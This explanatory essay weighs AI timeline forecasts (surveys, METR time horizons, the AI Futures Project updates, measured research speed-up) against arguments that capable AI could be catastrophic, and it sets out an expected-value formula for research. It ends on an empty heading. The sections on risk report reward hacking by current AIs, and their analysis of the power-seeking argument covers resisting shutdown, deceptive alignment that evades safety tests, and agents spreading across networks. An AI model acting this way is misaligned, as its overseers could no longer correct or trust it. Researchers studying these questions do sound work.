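# How timeline forecasts and catastrophic-risk arguments bear on prioritising AI safety research

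## Two arguments for AI safety research and what each must show

AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing severe harm. Most of it is technical. Researchers look for ways to give a system the goals its developers intend, detect when training has produced different ones, and keep such a system under control. A smaller part concerns policy, such as which tests a company should run before releasing a system. The harms that most motivate the field are catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. They include extinction and AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes.

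Much of this research prepares for AI more capable than any now in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Superintelligence means AI with abilities far beyond those of humans.

People who fund or do AI safety research have given two main reasons for doing it now. One is that advanced AI may arrive within a given time. The other is that highly capable AI could be catastrophic whenever it arrives, so even a low probability of catastrophe warrants work today. Advocates often fail to separate the two arguments, and critics sometimes answer one with evidence that bears only on the other.

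### Timelines and conditional risk

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated AI capability arrives. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a timeline for transformative AI with a median of 2038, meaning he thinks it is about as likely to arrive before that year as after it. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance of arrival on either side, so the median alone leaves out most of his forecast.

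The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Ord recounts that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, short timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within 30. Today, many people with long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Short, medium and long now mean roughly three years, ten years, and twenty years or more.

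Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that the capability has arrived. Any estimate of this risk is compatible with any forecast of when the capability will arrive. A person may expect AGI by 2030 and think it harmless, or expect it in 2090 and think it will probably kill everyone.

Multiplying the two figures makes sense only if they refer to the same capability. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His 20% estimate of the main danger applies to a later threshold, the "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives even odds that this threshold will come less than ten years after AGI. Combining his AGI date with his 20% would therefore place the danger about a decade too early, on his median estimate.

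### The arguments as premises

The argument from arrival runs as follows:

1. AI with a stated capability has a substantial chance of arriving within a given time, say ten years.
2. AI with that capability could cause a catastrophe.
3. Researchers must finish the work that would lower this risk before the AI arrives, and they need most of the available time.
4. Therefore they should start now.

A forecast supports only the first premise. The second needs separate reasons to think the technology is dangerous, and the third is a claim about how long research takes. The argument yields a deadline, which helps in choosing between projects. But if the named year passes without incident, the public may dismiss the people who named it. Ord expects this to happen in 2027 because so many media outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction.

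The argument from severity has a different first premise:

1. People will probably build highly capable AI at some point.
2. Whenever they build it, it has some chance, perhaps a low one, of causing a catastrophe.
3. The loss would be so great that even a low probability of it justifies a considerable effort at prevention.
4. Research can lower that probability, and work done now adds something that later work would not.
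5. Therefore researchers should start now.

Alexander published a well-known version in 2015, which *SSC Discussion*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reproduces. In paraphrase, his five premises are:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above the human level.
3. AI that far ahead will in time overpower humanity so completely that human survival depends on its goals agreeing with ours.
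4. Useful research on getting those goals right is possible today.
5. Given that it is possible, people probably should begin, since it is unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

None of the first three premises contains a date, and Alexander put more than 95% on each. He put around 50% on each of the last two. If the fifth figure is conditional on the fourth, as its wording suggests, the probability that all five premises are true is a little over 20%, and nearly all of the doubt is about the two premises on research. Few of his readers seriously challenged the first three premises, but many saw no point in working on the problem in 2015. They compared it to Alan Turing trying to solve computer hacking in 1945, when his best advice might have been to keep the punch cards in a locked box. Alexander gave reasons for rejecting the comparison, but he conceded a good deal to it by putting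 only around 50% on each of the last two premises.

A one-in-five chance that an argument's premises are all true may be enough to act on, depending on what the doubt is about. An even chance that early research is useless halves the expected benefit of funding it, which matters little if that benefit was many times the cost. Doubt about the fifth premise is harder to treat this way, because that premise compares working now with working later, and working later could be better even if research done now would succeed.

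One commenter in *SSC Discussion* objected that the first premise relies on an unstated assumption about timing after all. A person could accept the premise while believing that humanity has a 99% chance of destroying itself before strong AI, and that strong AI has less than a 1% chance of arriving before the year 3000. That person would have little reason to worry about AI now. The objection is logically correct, because the severity argument needs at least the weak claim that strong AI has a non-negligible chance of arriving within the period that present work can affect. Another commenter replied that timelines are rarely the real disagreement, since most sceptics doubt that an AI would want to hurt humans, and the objector largely agreed.

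### Evidence about dates and evidence about danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated the two questions in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015). He wrote that being concerned about superintelligence did not mean he thought it would happen soon, and that showing it is decades away does not refute the claim that most of the value at stake in the future depends on it. He borrowed an illustration from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a more advanced alien civilisation announced by radio that it would arrive in sixty years, nobody would shrug and say that sixty years is a long time.

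The illustration counters the inference from "distant" to "unimportant", but it assumes that the aliens are certain to come and have given a date. AI forecasts offer neither certainty nor a date. The story also leaves open whether anything done in the first decade would help. Yudkowsky admitted that AI research faced this difficulty, because the algorithms of 2015 were too weak to show most of the problems he expected from advanced systems, so researchers had no way to test solutions. That obstacle has since shrunk. *My AI Opinions* notes that many current AIs already cheat or exploit the reward signals that developers train them with, so researchers now have real cases to study.

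In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used timeline forecasts as evidence about risk. He asked fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of 80 respondents, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni regarded anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and he published the result as evidence that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He was arguing against *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

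Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Etzioni's survey did not ask about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and his answer was treated as evidence against a danger he believed in. Bostrom's book explicitly does not assume that a breakthrough is near. A survey that Bostrom cited did ask about danger, and more than half of its respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad on balance or an existential catastrophe. Dafoe and Russell were right about what Etzioni's survey could establish, since 75% of its respondents expected superintelligence eventually. Their reply does not rule out a weaker form of Etzioni's point. If superintelligence is more than 25 years off, work done today may address the wrong problems, which would be a reason to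 postpone it even if the danger is real.

### A formula for the value of research

The pieces fit together in an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Divide the future into periods t, such as decades. Then:

**Value of research = L × Σₜ p(t) × c(t) × a(t)**

- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- p(t) is the probability that the AI arrives in period t.
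- c(t) is the conditional risk for arrival in that period, without the extra research.
- a(t) is the share of that risk that the research removes, also called its tractability.

The product p(t) × c(t) is the probability that AI arrives in period t and causes a catastrophe. Multiplying this product by a(t) gives the amount by which the research lowers that probability. Summing the results over all periods and multiplying by L gives the expected loss that the research prevents, which a funder can compare with the cost of the research.

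Forecasts inform p. Arguments about severity inform c and L. Neither supplies a, which depends on what researchers can actually do.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) used an earlier, shorter version of this formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He took the value of a little extra work on a problem to be the probability of facing the problem times the probability that the extra work solves it. Splitting his second factor into c and a separates the size of the danger from the usefulness of the research, which helps because people who agree about one often disagree about the other.

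Suppose one technology has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Its risk of catastrophe over the ten years is 0.8%. A second technology has only a 10% chance of arriving in that time but a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, so its risk is 5%. The second risk is about six times the first, so ranking the two technologies by their timelines alone would put them in the wrong order.

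Where to spend money also depends on how much of each risk it could remove. If a given budget could remove a tenth of the first risk but only a hundredth of the second, it would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points if spent on the first and 0.05 if spent on the second. With equal losses, spending on the first risk would then be slightly better, even though that risk is smaller.

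Published figures for a are rare, but *My AI Opinions* contains numbers that imply a rough value. Alexander thinks that if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives pushed them, the first AIs past the point of no return would have a 50% chance of wanting to eliminate humanity. At the present level of effort, he puts the chance at 20%. The additional effort therefore removes 30 of 50 percentage points, an a of 60%. He also estimates that the risk of doom would differ by 20 percentage points between a very good alignment team, with ample computing power and years to work, and a mediocre one rushed by its company. (Alignment is the part of safety research that deals with an AI's goals.) These are one person's judgments about whole programmes of work. The a for one more researcher or grant would be far smaller, and nobody can work it out from these totals.

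### How the date still matters

Timelines still matter to the severity argument because p, c and a all depend on the arrival date t. People in the field call the product L × c(t) × a(t) leverage, meaning the expected effect of one's work if AI arrives at date t. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing every arrival date by both its probability and its leverage. It also argues that the value of a future without AI takeover depends on the date, differing by 30% to 50% between arrival in 2027 and arrival in 2035. A more exact formula would therefore make L depend on t as well.

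Leverage changes partly because work needs time to mature. Founding a research field, completing a doctorate or doing foundational research can be very valuable, but Ord observes that such projects take years to produce results. If arrival is two years away, their a is close to zero. In an earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord adds that some steps must follow others, which he calls serial depth, so extra people cannot fully replace lost years. He weighs this against nearsightedness, the difficulty of predicting far ahead which work will be relevant.

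Other people's efforts also grow, and an extra person tends to achieve more on a neglected problem, meaning one that few others are working on. Cotton-Barratt models this by assuming that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total resources devoted to it. An extra unit of work then raises that chance in inverse proportion to the total, so if the world will do twice as much work before a late arrival as before an early one, a unit aimed at the late arrival is worth half as much. Growth can also favour the later date because, as Forethought points out, money and trained researchers compound over time. Forethought also expects a later arrival to bring a slower takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Governments would then have more warning, which would lower c.

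Finally, humanity faces other existential risks before advanced AI arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) includes them by treating total existential risk as the cumulative probability of a catastrophe from any source. These risks lower p for late periods in the formula, since a civilisation that has already collapsed will not build the AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* accounts for them with a discount rate, in a model that also includes timelines, growing capital and diminishing returns. *My AI Opinions* gives admittedly invented figures of 5% each for self-destruction through bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline during a 30-year pause in AI development. If those chances are independent, they reduce the value of work aimed at an arrival thirty years away by about a seventh. This reduction is small compared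 with the uncertainty about conditional risk, which ranges from 20% to 50% in Alexander's estimates, depending on how hard companies try.

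## What forecasts of advanced AI establish

In the formula for the value of research, p(t) is the probability that AI of a stated capability arrives in period t. Forecasters estimate it mainly by surveying experts, extrapolating the length of the tasks AI can complete, and measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research. Their dates differ widely. The best-known expert survey puts human-level AI in the 2040s, while one group that relies on measured speed-up expects AI to take over AI research in 2027.

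### Surveys of experts

Survey researchers ask each respondent either for the probability that a capability will arrive by certain years or for the years by which that probability will reach certain levels. They fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. For any period, p(t) is how much the averaged curve rises.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation. In the latest large survey it covers, AI researchers' median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey one year earlier. The median forecast for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to deploy the machines, moved from 2164 to 2116.

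Deployment delays alone seem unlikely to explain a 69-year gap between building machines that are better than people at everything and using them. The gap suggests that many respondents have no settled view about dates. Even for a single definition, the wording of the question can shift the median forecast by 10 to 15 years.

The method also assumes that people who build AI systems can foresee when those systems will reach a given level. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) describes a striking failure of this foresight. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on par with the Millennium Prize problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

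Surveys go out of date quickly. The 2047 median comes from answers given in 2023, before developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data left out of the fitting, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets, and forecasting models that extrapolate the computing power available for training, now give central estimates in the 2030s.

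### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, maintains the most widely used trend line. Its researchers estimate how long human experts need for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, then give AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR first found that the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2024, estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

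To get a date, a forecaster chooses the horizon at which an AI would have the capability in question and counts the doublings still needed:

**Time until arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)**

Leading models reached an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026. If the capability requires a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, it is a little over nine doublings away. The AI would arrive in spring 2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in summer 2030 if each takes 5.5 months. Raising the requirement to three working years adds about six months at the faster rate. The calculation assumes that the trend continues, that success on test tasks carries over to real work, and that reaching some particular horizon amounts to having the capability.

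METR's tests also have too few long tasks for the newest models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated a 50% horizon of around 40 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, but the longest task in the set took 30 hours. In a November 2026 update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* defends the method by arguing that the slope of the trend matters more than any one model's position on it. If the trend holds, it makes little difference whether the true horizon today is 12 hours or 16.

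In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) also disputes the slope, using data released by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) were 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A fixed 33-fold gap would amount to five doublings, a delay of only about 20 months at the current rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

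The evidence for a widening gap covers only a few months. The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison were also converted from a general capability index rather than measured directly, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Naam's data still give good reason to doubt that an AI with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks could do a year of an engineer's actual job.

### Measuring the speed-up of AI research

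If AI takes over part of AI research, progress may speed up, bringing advanced AI earlier than a steady trend implies. Sarma and colleagues call this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and note that companies are best placed to track it. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the procedure. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the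 index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

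The published evidence for these conclusions is thin. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it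 access and free use of their models.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, and Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
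2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need compute of their own. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the necessary factor may be around ten.

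Karthik Tadepalli (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later changed position. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to fit those findings, but the figure came from emoji reactions to polls on the company's chat system. Tadepalli calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would sooner dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger, but not by much.

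METR has itself been wary of such self-reports. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Counts of output can also mislead. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

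Tadepalli also objects to step 2, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy them more experimental compute. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

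Anthropic's models may have improved twice as fast regardless of who is right about the cause, but the cause affects forecasts of further progress. If AI caused the acceleration, progress may keep speeding up, because better AI can help produce still better AI. If the cause was extra experimental compute, further acceleration would depend on how quickly the company can pay for and obtain more chips.

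### The AI Futures Project's forecasts during 2026

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff. It published three updates in 2026, each using different evidence.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) extrapolates METR's time horizons to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his judgment of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus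 4.6.

By August the group wanted a better method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method based on company revenue and another, their favourite, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

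**Time until arrival = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. Growing that amount from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The required uplift is easier to estimate than a required time horizon, but the present uplift is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and an Anthropic staff survey found 4. The METR figure is probably an underestimate, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Changing only the present uplift moves the date to spring 2030 if it is 1.04 and to autumn 2027 if it is 4.

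After weighing all the methods, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. These dates were only slightly earlier than before. All three methods gave similar results, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods extrapolate the recent growth of the same few companies' products.

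METR's report moved the forecasts much further. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) turned to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

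The authors took METR's doubling and its guess of 80%, and inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They then tried several ways of projecting it forward:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
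| Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the model that had just failed to predict the present, although the authors had by then restricted it to runs that match METR's estimate. They call their analysis of the failure highly preliminary. They also warn that staff reports may be too optimistic, and that they published in haste and may have made modelling errors. METR's report was their biggest source, and their argument is conditional on METR being right. Readers outside Anthropic cannot check whether METR is right, because most of the important evidence is not public.

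### Other forecasts after METR's report

Others who took METR's findings seriously reached somewhat later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Several of these forecasters want AI development paused.

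Automating AI research would not necessarily lead straight to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) became much more confident that automation would come early, but only moderately more confident that runaway progress would follow. Davidson reasons that extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the view that such a shortage would prevent any large speed-up. A shortage could still appear later. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also expanded its experimental compute, the evidence rules out even less than Davidson thinks.

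People with long timelines often expect progress to stall after AI research is automated, because AI would need data from other fields that is hard to collect. METR did not study progress after that point, so someone who expects superintelligence late for this reason could accept every number in its report and still forecast the same date.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd compared forecasts, including some from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

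| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
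| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were well above most other people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the first two rows show. Todd also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027.

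These errors are not independent. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, and many people, including Todd, forecast a rate between it and the older, slower trend. Someone who had assumed the faster trend would continue would have done well on nearly every line of the table, so these are closer to one large error than to six. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

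The forecasting record is a reason to adopt earlier dates than most expert forecasts give, but it is weaker support for the earliest forecasts. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, but the AI Futures Project judged in August that events overall were moving only 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. Every question in the table was settled within two years, so the results don't show how well anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

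### What "short" and "long" have come to mean

The survey median of 2047 is 21 years away, which would have counted as nearly short in the older usage that Ord describes but counts as long today. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for some definitions of AGI have fallen from 50 years to five.

The timescales that sceptics dispute have shortened as well. In 2016, Etzioni's respondents could put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and Etzioni found that reassuring. In an essay of November 2026, Tadepalli rejects the idea that superintelligence will arrive within about a year, but a person could agree with the whole essay and still expect it in 2030. Readers of older arguments about what to do "if timelines are short" therefore need to check how many years "short" meant, because advice for someone with 15 years to prepare may be useless to someone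 with two.

Forecasters also differ in which event they are predicting. Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean by their "timeline", including AI taking over AI research, the point of no return, and visible AI takeover. Two people who both say 2028 may therefore expect the same event years apart.

### What follows from a forecast

A forecast can justify urgency. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right, a safety project that needs five years will probably finish too late to affect the first Superhuman AI Researcher. Sarma and colleagues point out that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Ord argues for planning with a broad distribution because of the same uncertainty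 about dates.

Forecasts also affect the choice of research method. Advanced AI that arrives within two years will probably be developed from today's language models, so researchers can learn about it by studying the models they already have. If it arrives in 2047, it may work quite differently, so the case for research that does not depend on the details of current systems is stronger.

These forecasts need adjusting before anyone uses them as p(t), because p(t) has to include the chance that somebody deliberately slows AI development, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody does. A funder who thinks a deliberate slowdown is 30% likely should apply the project's forecast only to the remaining 70%.

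A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive does not show that it will be dangerous. In November METR also published a separate judgment on risk, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Fast progress was therefore compatible with low risk at the time. The risk from later models may be higher, but the evidence for that has to come from how the models behave and what they could do.

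A forecast date also does not show that research would help. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast of an event about whether a particular action would change that probability. They suggest asking forecasters conditional questions instead, such as how a timeline would change under a different policy. For safety research, the corresponding question is how much a given programme would lower the risk, and none of the forecasts described here addresses it.

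## Why highly capable AI might be catastrophic whenever it arrives

The most discussed reason to think that conditional risk, c(t), is substantial is that an AI with its own goals may try to gain power over humans. This argument does not depend on when such an AI arrives. People who have considered it disagree widely about the chance of doom, with individual estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranging from below 0.01% to 99.9%.

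### The argument from power-seeking

The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument under the name "Problem of Power-Seeking". It has five steps:

1. Some advanced AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Power is useful for most goals, so many of these systems will seek it.
3. People will build and deploy such systems despite the danger.
4. Some of the systems will obtain a great deal of power.
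5. The result will be catastrophic for humans.

A person who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, gets a total risk of 33%, while a person who gives each step 40% gets 1%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce a thirtyfold disagreement about the total. The argument also covers only one route to catastrophe. Bales and colleagues leave out misuse and human error, which would add to c.

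The philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports the first step by pointing out that systems with goals are well suited to complex real-world tasks. Developers may build such systems on purpose, or training on complex tasks may produce goals that nobody intended. The engineer Eric Drexler replies that developers could and should build highly capable AI without goals in this sense. Other writers argue, more theoretically, that people could exploit any AI whose choices did not maximise some expected value, so a sufficiently advanced AI would be a maximiser. In separate papers, Elliott Thornley and Bales have argued that being advanced and being a maximiser are less closely connected than this argument implies.

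Recent developments support Carlsmith's practical argument, since AI companies now sell agents that work for hours towards an assigned result. But the power-seeking argument probably depends on AI that keeps pursuing a goal for months or years and across many tasks, and an agent that spends an afternoon fixing software falls short of that.

The second step relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for many different final goals. For example, an AI that only wanted to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or buy computing power. Some critics dispute particular subgoals. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. Dmitri Gallow concludes that only some of the proposed subgoals are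 plausibly convergent.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises a more serious difficulty. The goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have, and developers' intentions, training methods and training data all limit these. If developers mostly produce systems with unusual goals, such as deferring to their users, it hardly matters that power would help with most of the goals those systems could have had. Bales and colleagues agree that the argument would be stronger if its defenders focused on likely goals instead of all possible ones. They add that some critics make the same mistake, since Gallow's negative results assume that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires.

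The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so even a very intelligent AI might not see that its harmful goals were wrong. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at finding means to ends. But they think that only an AI able to reflect on its own goals would threaten humanity, and that such an AI would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues answer that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. These examples show that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but they do not indicate how often an AI would have bad ones.

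Much therefore depends on how well developers can choose an AI's goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker is optimistic, because humans design these systems and can design safe ones. Companies also have a commercial reason to try, since a catastrophe would be bad for business. The reply is that current training methods give developers only indirect control. In reinforcement learning, they run a system on a task, score the result and adjust the system so that it scores better next time. This can go wrong in two ways:

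- **Reward misspecification.** The score rewards behaviour that the developers did not want. One team trained an AI to win a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points, and it steered in circles collecting points.
- **Goal misgeneralisation.** The system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. An AI that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters also learned to pick up shields, and it went on collecting them in places with no monsters.

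Both cases are harmless games. They are good evidence that a system can end up with a goal its developers did not choose, even when the task is simple, but much weaker evidence that such a goal would make seizing power worthwhile.

Companies might deploy a dangerous system because they do not take the risk seriously or because they fear losing to a competitor. Governments face competitive pressure too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary as ruling out a pause because China would not join it. Companies might also fail to notice the danger. In deceptive alignment, a system appears safe during development but becomes dangerous once it is in use, so passing a safety test would be weak evidence of safety.

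Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems could gain power. They might be far better than people at useful activities such as persuasion, weapons research or trading. They might be very numerous, because software is easy to copy. Or people might hand them power, for example if a military let AI control its drones. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described how AI agents could gain power without suddenly seizing it, by earning money, buying their own computing power and spreading across networks.

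The last step in the argument is that powerful AI systems would compete with humans for resources, or disempower them to prevent interference. This would not follow if the systems cared even moderately about people, so the step depends on what values training gives them. Bales and colleagues take the whole argument to aim at plausibility, not proof, and consider most disputes about it unsettled. In 2022, Carlsmith estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%.

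### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

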